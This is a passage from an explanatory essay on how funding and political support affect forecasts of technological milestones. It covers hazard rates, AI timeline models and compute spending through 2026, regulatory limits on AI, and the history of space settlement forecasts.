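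It therefore helps to list possible shocks before thinking about individual payers. For each shock, the forecaster estimates its yearly chance and asks who would still be paying afterwards. For example, a deep recession might have a 2 percent yearly chance, a hostile change of government 2 percent and an accident 1 percent. If any one of these would remove too many payers for the work to continue, the hazard rate is about 5 percent a year. Shared shocks can also raise support, as the 1973 oil embargo did for solar research in the United States and Japan.

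### Counting effort instead of years

Another approach is to estimate the effort remaining before a milestone, then how long that effort will take. Suppose a milestone requires as many more researcher-years as the field has already put in, and the number of researchers has been growing 11 percent a year. The work will take 6.3 years if that growth continues, 9.1 years if the number of researchers stops growing, and 18 years if it halves, with no date possible if everyone leaves.

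This is easy when we know how much effort a technology requires, but for a new technology we usually don't. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, developed a method for such cases and applied it to artificial general intelligence that costs no more than a person doing the same work. He treated AI research since 1956 as a series of trials that had all failed so far, each with the same unknown chance of success.

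Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success, which Davidson considered far too high for an ambitious technology. He favored a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for the first year of research, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. In his preferred version of the rule, if the first trial has a 1 in N chance, the next trial after n failures has a 1 in (N + n) chance. Sixty-four years of failure therefore lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, because early success was already unlikely.

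The definition of a trial determines whether support matters to the forecast. Davidson compared three definitions.

| What counts as one trial | What produces more trials | Central estimate of success by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | Time passing | 4% |
| A 1% increase in all the researcher-years spent so far | Adding researchers quickly | 8% |
| A 1% increase in the most compute ever used to train one system | Bigger budgets or cheaper chips | 15% |

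Davidson used percentage increases because he did not know the required effort even to within a factor of ten. He therefore treated going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years as no more or less likely to bring success than going from 100,000 to 200,000, which he acknowledged was a substantial assumption. The 15 percent for compute is also partly due to a different starting point, since he gave half the weight to the idea that serious attempts began only when enough computing power to match a human brain became affordable.

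The definitions give quite different results when support is lost. Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers was growing 11 percent a year. If the number had stopped growing in 2020, his central inputs would give about a 5 percent chance of success by 2036 instead of 8 percent. If the number had halved, the chance would be about 3 percent. The estimate based on calendar years stays at 4 percent in every case, even if no researchers are left.

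The compute definition falls between these two, because chips get cheaper even when AI budgets do not grow. Davidson assumed that a dollar would buy 100 times as much computing in 2036 as in 2020. With no growth in spending, that would produce about 460 trials. Raising the largest training budget from $4.6 million to $100 million would bring the total to about 770, and a $100 billion budget would bring it to nearly 1,470. Developers passed $100 million well before 2026. But the first 460 trials also depend on support, since other customers have to keep paying for better chips.

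Davidson's percentages are now mainly useful for comparing definitions. He deliberately ignored evidence about how well AI systems were performing and called the result a starting point for others to update. By January 2026 the two lead forecasters at the AI Futures Project had median dates of about 2030 and 2035.

### Writing a forecast that someone can check

A conditional forecast is useful only if a stranger could later tell whether its condition was met. "If funding remains adequate" is too vague, because people will disagree about what was adequate once they know the result. A usable version might read: "If Congress provides at least $500 million a year, in 2026 dollars, in every budget from 2027 to 2036, there is an 80 percent chance that the programme reaches the milestone by the end of 2036. Otherwise the chance is 10 percent." The forecast should also name the document that will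 be used to check the budget figure and define the milestone just as precisely.

The forecaster must then estimate the chance that the condition will be met. Suppose that chance is 60 percent, and the milestone is 80 percent likely if the condition is met and 10 percent likely if it is not. The overall chance of reaching the milestone is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52 percent. The fusion planners of 1976 attached a budget to each date, which few forecasters do, but they did not estimate how likely Congress was to provide the money.

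All three estimates can be scored with the Brier score, a common measure that squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If Congress cuts the programme and it misses the milestone, the forecaster above scores 0.36 on funding, 0.01 on the "otherwise" forecast and 0.27 on the overall forecast. A rival who agreed about the engineering but was 95 percent sure of the funding scores 0.90 on funding and 0.59 overall. Scoring only the conditional forecasts would produce a tie and hide the rival's bad judgment about Congress. One result can be luck, so these comparisons mean little until each forecaster has made dozens of forecasts.

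A government also cannot use a conditional forecast to predict what would happen if it guaranteed the money, because funders tend to stay with projects that are going well. Suppose half of a group of projects are promising. Funders stay with 90 percent of the promising projects and 30 percent of the others. With steady support, 80 percent of the promising projects and 20 percent of the others succeed. Then 65 percent of the projects that keep their funding succeed, but only 50 percent would succeed if the government funded every project to the end.

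### Common errors

Forecasters can easily count lost support twice. Farmer and Lafond point out that their measured errors already include occasional sharp breaks in past trends. A forecaster who uses their error range and then subtracts a further allowance for withdrawn support counts some of the same events again. An average pace can lead to the same mistake. If a technology doubled once a year during eight years with support and a quarter as fast during four years without it, its average pace was 0.75 doublings a year. A forecaster can use that average alone, or combine the pace of the supported years with a hazard rate for losing support, but combining the average with a hazard rate exaggerates the delay.

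Treating a plan as a prediction is the opposite mistake. A plan gives the date the work will finish if the money arrives and the engineering goes well. In the ten-doubling example that date is year 10, and at a 5 percent hazard rate the chance of meeting it is 60 percent even without technical problems. Planners also tend to be optimistic about the engineering. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

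The last error is to blame funding for every missed forecast. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down, before the result is known, how much progress to expect from a smaller budget. Suppose the forecast was ten doublings in ten years on the full budget and seven on half of it. The government halves the budget, and the programme achieves four doublings. The cut accounts for three of the six missing doublings. The other three are due to the technology, how the programme was managed, or a bad forecast.

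## Advanced AI forecasts and the money and politics behind them

Most forecasts of advanced AI extend trends that developers have kept up by using much more computing power, or compute, every year. Compute costs money, so these forecasts carry the same funding risk as the 1970s forecasts of Mars landings and fusion plants. The hazard calculation in the previous section also applies to AI, once we know who is paying and what could make them stop.

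### Who pays in late 2026

Five American technology companies buy most of the AI hardware. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up these companies' capital spending, which is mostly on data centres and chips but includes unrelated items such as Amazon's warehouses.

| Year | Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle | Compared with US GDP |
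|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

Spending in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP. So far the companies are spending roughly what they said they would. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four largest spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

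Together, the five companies no longer generate enough cash to cover their spending. According to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), they spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, and only Microsoft paid for everything out of operating cash. The others drew on reserves or raised money. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) puts their bond issues in the first nine months of 2026 at $218 billion. Continued spending therefore also depends on lenders' willingness to fund it.

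Customers pay much less than this, though their payments are growing very fast. In the third quarter, Anthropic sold $17 billion of AI services and OpenAI sold $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). Their combined sales were about an eighth of what the five big companies spent on equipment in a quarter. The comparison is a little unfair, because the equipment will last for several years and the big companies also earn money from AI in their own products.

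Press reports usually give a larger number, the run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the two developers' combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, after growing more than fourfold in 2025. By the end of October, Anthropic's alone was $81 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The Axios report *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in late September, while four times its third-quarter sales is only $40 billion. Rapid growth within the quarter may explain part of the difference, but recorded sales are a safer basis for forecasts.

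Customers can eventually pay for the trend only if AI companies' revenue grows at a rate that nobody has yet seen at this size. Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, which relays an article in The Economist, gives two forecasts of Anthropic's revenue in 2030: $414 billion from one investment bank, and $636 billion from Goldman Sachs, which was managing the company's share sale. OpenAI expects its own revenue to be $446 billion. The two companies' combined sales would then rise from about $88 billion in 2026 to between $860 billion and $1,082 billion in 2030, which requires growth of 77 to 87 percent every year. Even the higher total is slightly less than the five big companies may spend on equipment in 2027. The two companies' income is also concentrated, because software engineers account for most of the spending on AI agents, and many of them have begun switching to cheaper models.

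Investors cover the difference for now. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the market valued it at about $1.8 trillion after its first day. It has promised to spend $900.9 billion, about half of it by the end of 2030. Some of its investors also sell it chips or computing. AMD, Broadcom and Google were part of a group expected to invest $26 billion in the company. If buyers lost interest in AI, these suppliers would lose sales at the same time as their investments lost value. Relying on several funders is much less safe than it looks when the same shock could hit them all.

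Governments buy relatively little AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers, a tiny amount compared with private spending. Governments matter more as investors, through Gulf sovereign funds and Chinese state funds for chipmaking, and they matter most because they can refuse permission.

### How firm the spending is

Wachter and Wachter argue that the big companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment. They calculate that the spending estimated for 2027 makes sense if productivity in the AI sector jumps by a factor of about 2.7. This spending is therefore evidence of what executives expect, and it would fall if they changed their minds.

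Some investors already have doubts. In a Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS Intelligence, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the big companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16 percent wanted companies to invest more. Customers seem steadier. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American firms in mid-2026, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

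Contracts also keep the spending going for a while. UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) reports that Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion in leases and other obligations. Oracle expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029. Such commitments are an example of the momentum that Thomas Hughes described, and a reason to set a lower hazard rate for 2027 than for 2029. A cut announced next year would probably affect only part of the equipment due that year, but companies have not yet committed most of the money for the end of the decade.

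### Willingness to spend as an input

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made spending an explicit part of an AI forecast. In her draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, she used the human brain as a guide to how much compute it would take to train a system that could transform the economy. She then estimated when someone would be able and willing to buy that much, based on the price of compute, the efficiency of algorithms, and what she called willingness to spend.

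In her central case, the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025. The cost would then double about every two years until it reached 1 percent of US GDP, after which it could grow only as fast as the economy. Her median date was around 2050.

This improved on extrapolating from past results, because readers who disagreed with the spending assumption could change it and see how the forecast date moved. But spending only rises in the central path, with no year in which investors or a government withdraw support. Her forecast was therefore conditional on continued support, and she did not estimate how likely that was.

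### Why time horizons should follow compute

More recent forecasts often use the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a 50 percent time horizon of two hours means an AI agent should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The tasks are mostly in software, and the AI usually finishes them much faster than a person would. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

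Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to this trend if developers' compute grew more slowly. They start with two quantities: C, the compute used to train a model, and A, a multiplier for better algorithms. If A is 2, the same compute goes twice as far. The time horizon Y depends on the product of the two:

Y = F(A × C)

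Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

This is the research equation described earlier, with compute for experiments in place of researchers. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much additional experiments help.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can stay steady only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, which happens when

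growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Now let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when A × C rises by 1 percent. The time horizon then grows at γ times the combined growth of C and A. If compute for training and compute for experiments both grow at rate g, this becomes

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant over that period. If γ stays constant, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's, so halving compute's growth rate would also halve the time horizon's.

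They estimate γ at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95. With those figures, doubling training compute alone raises the time horizon by 37 percent. Doubling all research compute raises it by about 85 percent once the algorithms have caught up.

#### The test on two model families

The argument holds only if γ is the same for small and large models. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each come in several sizes, trained with different amounts of compute but nearly the same methods. If γ is the same, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families.

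It roughly did. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families across 30 data points, and 95 percent after an adjustment for the larger Llama models, which Meta had trained on no more data than the smaller ones. But Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened a little at the top, which may mean that larger models gain less from additional compute. They do not regard the test as decisive.

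#### The projected delays

One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in the press, in which growth slows from about 2028. If the old trend continued, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029. With slower compute growth, it would reach that point in 2033. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer at 80 percent reliability because AI systems reach high reliability later, so more of the remaining progress must happen after compute growth slows. Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen the delay further. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall as models grew, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

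All this assumes that compute, not research labour, limits progress in algorithms. The assumption rules out software feedback, in which AI systems improve AI methods fast enough that progress speeds up without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their projection holds only until such feedback begins. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent rather than 50.

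### What the measurements of 2026 do to the projection

The length of tasks AI can complete has grown faster than the trend of doubling every seven months. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in February, in the *International AI Safety Report*, that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. At the seven-month rate, going from half an hour to three hours would take 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the 80 percent time horizon, the length of task AI can complete with 80 percent reliability, passed three hours in April. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

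This changes the projected dates a great deal. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take a little over six more doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, AI gets there in early 2029, the date Whitfill and colleagues got from the old trend. If each takes four months, AI gets there in the autumn of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's compute is due to start. The four-year delay would then disappear even if their formula were exactly right. Month-long tasks at 80 percent reliability are more exposed to the slowdown, since AI would not reach them until early 2028 even at the faster pace.

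There are several reasons not to trust the faster dates too much. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, attributes much of the speed to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts, and predicts that the pace will drop once this training takes up a sizeable share of compute. The tests are also reaching the limit of what they can measure. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and METR (2026) had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, with estimates for the rest. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, but it also warns that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

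Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the old trend covers that easier range, so the relation between compute and time horizon measured there may not hold for tasks that take weeks.

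### Compute growth after 2028

The projected slowdown in compute has two main causes: big projects take longer to build, and the money for them may run out.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year of lead time, the wait between planning a project and using the result. Renting chips takes almost no time. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and at around $300 billion the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. When Epoch AI made this estimate, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2 times a year. At that pace a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

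Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is fewer than two tenfold increases, so one additional wait at the end would add less than two years. Epoch AI's delay is longer because investors wait at every stage to see what the last expansion earned before paying for the next, and each expansion takes longer to show results. Epoch AI says the effect could be half as large. Developers can also begin paperwork early, and xAI built a data centre with 100,000 chips in 122 days. Spending by the big companies almost doubled in 2026, which suggests that many investors have not waited.

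In *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov calculated that the compute in a leading training system was growing 3.55 times a year. Chips were getting about 1.4 times better per dollar each year, and growing budgets accounted for the rest. On that trend, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought $140 billion was borderline plausible and $770 billion was out of reach unless AI had become a huge commercial success by then. Using a $140 billion system for a few months would cost roughly $10 billion if the system lasts four years, which is more than three times Cotra's central figure for 2028.

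This slowdown could happen without any budget cuts, because once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as chips improve. Compute would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but at 1.4 times a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. A commenter on the post expected chip production to keep rising and put the later growth at 1.56 times a year. The table combines these rates with the proportional rule, assuming that today's four-month doubling corresponds to compute growth of 3.55 times a year.

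| Yearly growth in compute | Time horizon doubles every | Time to go from 16-hour tasks to month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55 times | 4 months | 14 months |
| 1.56 times | 11 months | 3 years 3 months |
| 1.4 times | 15 months | 4 years 3 months |

Progress would probably slow some time after compute growth did. Another commenter expected a lag of two or three years while developers learned to use the compute they already had, so a halt to compute growth in 2029 might become obvious only in 2031 or 2032.

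The slowdown matters more because AI handles much shorter tasks in ordinary work than benchmarks suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with data OpenAI and Google have published on their staff's use of AI. The tasks AI completed with 80 percent success were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI (after Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests) and 9 minutes at Google. The METR-style estimates were 33 and 41 times longer. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, or 20 months at the fast pace and more than six years at the slowest pace in the table. Naam also thinks the gap is widening. Forecasters interested in when AI can do real jobs should therefore expect more of the necessary progress to come after 2028 than the benchmark suggests.

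### AI that speeds up AI research

Software feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research, is the main reason to doubt that a compute slowdown would matter so much. METR investigated Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the company's AI had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR credits most of the acceleration to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders cannot check the part that matters most for a long forecast.

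Others think money explains more of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of it. Both explanations fit the same chart, but acceleration that came from AI researchers could continue after spending stops growing, while acceleration that came from spending would end.

Whitfill and colleagues' formula that includes labour can be used to estimate how much AI researchers would have to contribute if compute growth slowed. If compute grew 1.4 times a year instead of 3.55, and the number of researchers grew 60 percent a year, as OpenAI's staff has, the time horizon would grow at 38 percent of its old rate. To keep the old rate, total research labour, human and AI together, would have to grow about elevenfold every year. That is possible for a while, since developers can run many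 copies of a model and each version may be a better researcher than the last. But the copies need compute too, and the formula assumes that more thinking can always replace some experiments. If it can't, a shortage of chips would limit progress even with a vast number of AI researchers.

#### The 2027 forecast and its condition

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward sharply. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

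They used several methods, including extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment, which gave 2027, and extending the speedup that developers report from using AI, which gave mid-2028. The speed of the revision is a reason for caution, since less than three months earlier the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of the acceleration that METR's report implied for November below 4 percent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had also begun using revenue to forecast capability in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, so their forecast depends directly on what customers will pay. Mowshowitz, who expects rapid progress, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

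The forecast excludes a "substantial deliberate slowdown", which the forecasters want, and it includes no probability that one will happen. For example, a reader might think the superhuman researcher is 60 percent likely by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 10 percent likely with one. If the reader also gives a slowdown a 25 percent chance, the overall probability is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 47.5 percent, which is slightly below even odds.

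If the AI Futures Project is right about the technology, its early dates have the advantage of leaving investors little time to lose interest. If its dates are several years too early, development would continue into a period when budgets, contracts and compute growth are all less certain.

### Why most forecasters expected too little

So far, people who expected fast AI progress have been more accurate. In October 2026, Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Professional-grade forecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts underestimated it less, and heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94 percent by September.

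The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In *AI #196*, his newsletter for the last week of November 2026, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

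Forecasters also underestimated revenue. The best of them expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. The scenario *AI 2027* projected $38 billion for the largest AI company in September, when Anthropic's figure was around $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the end of the year was too high.

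Todd attributes his error partly to his uncertainty over whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. It did last, and spending kept growing too. His evidence therefore shows that forecasters were too cautious about what AI developers can do with rapidly growing budgets, but it cannot show what happens when budgets stop growing, because they never did during those 18 months. RAND's space panel also made its forecasts during a budget surge, though its errors went in the opposite direction.

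### Limits on research and limits on release

Political opposition could slow AI even if investors keep funding it. The effect on a forecast depends on whether the limits apply to building new systems or to selling them, because a developer barred from selling a model can still use it to develop the next one.

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would move over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's prediction is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options.

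Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thought a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning. That seems a serious problem for anyone hoping a limit would delay a milestone, since reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. A perplexity limit on its own would probably redirect compute more than reduce it. It would slow research only if it covered models that companies use internally and the companies also found a way to measure other kinds of training.

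Research largely continues when a company withholds a model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after it did badly in safety tests. The company released a successor in November. Axios reported that month that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees thought their companies' strongest internal models were unsafe to release, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use.

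Withholding releases for a long time could reduce the money available for AI development. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone, and the company owes $70.7 billion under its contracts in the twelve months from the end of September. A developer that went a year without a new product might struggle to pay for its compute. Withholding models also distorts the evidence about AI progress, because METR's public chart covers only released models. If companies kept their best systems to themselves, the chart would flatten while research continued, and a forecaster could mistake this for a stall in progress.

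The bills before the US Congress differ in the same way. In October, Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. The blocking power would affect a few models, late in their development. A law requiring approval before a large training run would affect research directly, because developers would have to wait before they had a model to use.

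Opposition to data centres also affects research, though with a delay. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local campaigns, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents mostly object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national halt to new data centres. Large data centres take two or three years to build, so blocking one now reduces compute around 2028 or 2029, when growth may already be slowing for lack of money.

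Local refusals would have to be very common to change a forecast date by much. If compute is growing 2.2 times a year and opponents stop a tenth of it, developers reach a given level about seven weeks late. If they stop half, the delay is ten or eleven months. Companies can also build in another state or country. But a national ban in the country with the most AI compute would stop growth there altogether.

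| Limit | Effect on research | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| Company withholds a model | Little at first, then less money | Stops that model |
| Court order against a dangerous model | Little, unless it also covers internal use | Stops that model |
| Agreed limit on perplexity | Slows one kind of training if it covers internal models | Delays stronger models |
| Approval before large training runs | Slows it directly | Delays later models |
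| Local refusals of data centres | Slows it slightly after two or three years | Leaves less compute for customers |
| Halt to large training runs in every leading country | Slows it sharply | Existing models stay on sale |

### Rivalry between states

Competition between the United States and China strengthens political support for AI. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and both governments treat AI as a matter of military and economic power. This gives politicians a reason to permit data centres that local voters dislike and to reject limits that a rival might ignore. The competition could also bring in public money if private investors left, just as competition with the Soviet Union brought public money to NASA.

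Rivalry also slows some research. American export rules forbid selling the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, although those companies can still rent computing power abroad. The rules probably do not delay the world's most advanced AI, since they mainly hold back China, which is behind.

A halt in one country would delay the leading edge only until the other caught up. If the rival were a year behind and kept its pace, progress would be delayed by about a year and then continue at the rival's speed. The delay would be longer if the rival had been copying the leader's methods or buying its chips. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, called in November for a pause until alignment and security are much better, and the AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. An agreement that covered both countries could delay milestones by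 as long as it held. Governments would have a better chance of enforcing one now, while training the strongest models still takes enormous data centres, than after better algorithms make smaller ones sufficient.

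## Space settlement forecasts and who would pay

AI developers already have paying customers and may reach their next milestones within a few years. People who want to settle the Moon or Mars have neither advantage. The credibility of their forecasts depends largely on how long someone would have to keep funding the work, which varies widely between three milestones that people often treat as one.

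On a visit, a crew lands, works for a while and comes home, as the Apollo crews did. A staffed base always has people in it, but the crews rotate and live on supplies from Earth. A self-sustaining settlement could survive if the supply ships stopped.

A visit needs support for perhaps ten or fifteen years, including development, and a base needs it for as long as it exists. A settlement needs it until residents can make everything they need to survive, including medicines, computer chips and parts for the machines that produce their air. Elon Musk, founder of the rocket company SpaceX, wrote in 2017 that a self-sustaining city on Mars would take about a million people and 40 to 100 years of flights.

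### Plans and forecasts since 1972

| Plan | Date | Who was to pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerard O'Neill's orbital colonies, 1974 | 10,000 people in orbit by 1988 | US government, then buyers of solar electricity | Never funded |
| Planetary Society study, 1984 | Asteroid visit leaving in 2000, Mars landing in the same decade | NASA | Never funded |
| Space Exploration Initiative, 1989 | Return to the Moon, then Mars by 2019 | Congress | Congress refused nearly all the money |
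| Constellation, 2004 | Return to the Moon by 2020 | Congress | Cancelled in 2010 |

Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill wanted to build rotating cylinders in space from material mined on the Moon, and thought the largest could house millions of people by 2008. Unusually, he identified customers who would fund the project by buying electricity. Residents would build satellites to beam solar power to Earth, and the sales would repay the cost. In 1974 he estimated that the first colony would cost about $31 billion in 1972 dollars. A 1975 NASA study estimated about $190 billion for a different design, nearly five times as much after inflation. Both estimates relied on cheap launches from the Space Shuttle, which ended up costing about $1.5 billion a flight, so the plan to fund colonies through electricity sales was never tested.

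*Visions of Spaceflight* describes three plans commissioned in 1984 by the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. The engineers assumed that NASA's Shuttle and future space station would carry everything. A 30-day survey of sites for a lunar base needed 12 Shuttle launches, but NASA never managed more than nine in a year. The plans also needed the station to be a spaceport, while the White House had agreed to pay for an orbiting laboratory. A forecaster can miss this dependence on other programs because the plan's own budget leaves them out.

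President George H. W. Bush announced the Space Exploration Initiative on the twentieth anniversary of the first Moon landing. NASA's planners estimated that it would cost around $500 billion over 20 to 30 years, and Congress quickly lost interest. President George W. Bush tried again in 2004 with the programme that became Constellation. An independent committee reported in 2009 that Constellation needed about $3 billion a year more than it was getting, and that otherwise a crew would not land on the Moon until well into the 2030s, if ever. President Obama moved to cancel the programme the next year, after NASA had spent roughly $9 billion on it. Congress saved the Orion crew capsule and ordered a new large rocket, the Space Launch System, and NASA now uses both for its Moon missions.

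In *Humans to Mars* (2001), David Portree counts more than 1,000 crewed Mars mission studies from about 1950 to 2000. He thinks planners often ignored or misunderstood how much politics had shaped and defeated earlier plans. The large number of studies is weak evidence of how close anyone was to going, since a study costs almost nothing compared with a mission.

### The station that arrived early

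Space forecasts have erred in both directions. *Reality Check*, a 1996 book by Brad Wieners and David Pescovitz, averaged experts' dates for more than 50 future events. Dale Skran of the National Space Society, which campaigns for settlement, compares the book's space forecasts with what happened (Skran, 2026). On average, the experts expected a working space station in 2004 and people on Mars in 2020. The first long-term crew reached the International Space Station in November 2000, about four years earlier than forecast, and nobody has been to Mars.

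The two forecasts differed in how much support their projects already had. By 1996 several governments had agreed to build the space station and factories were making its parts, but nobody had agreed to pay for going to Mars. The House of Representatives had come within one vote of cancelling the station in 1993. Russia joined later that year, which gave the US government another reason to fund it, because the work would keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills elsewhere.

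Forecasts of how many people would live in space did much worse. In 1980 the rocket engineer Robert Truax forecast that 50,000 people would be living and working in space by 2000, as the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson recalled in Natural History in 2006, but the actual number was three.

### Musk's dates for Mars

Musk's dates differ from the earlier ones because he controls a company that builds rockets.

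| When Musk spoke | When people would go to Mars | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2021 at best | 10 |
| 2016 | 2024 | 8 |
| 2020 | 2026 | 6 |
| 2024 | 2028, if uncrewed landings went well | 4 |
| July 2026 | 2031 to 2033 | 5 to 7 |

The latest date comes from iXBT.com's *Илон Маск назвал сроки высадки людей на Марсе* (2026). Musk attached conditions to most of the other dates, and in 2011 he gave 15 to 20 years as the worst case. Even so, over 15 years his predicted wait has shortened from ten years to about six. If it kept shrinking at that pace, people would leave for Mars around 2049. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but unlike the latest date, this estimate allows for the tendency of Musk's forecasts to slip.

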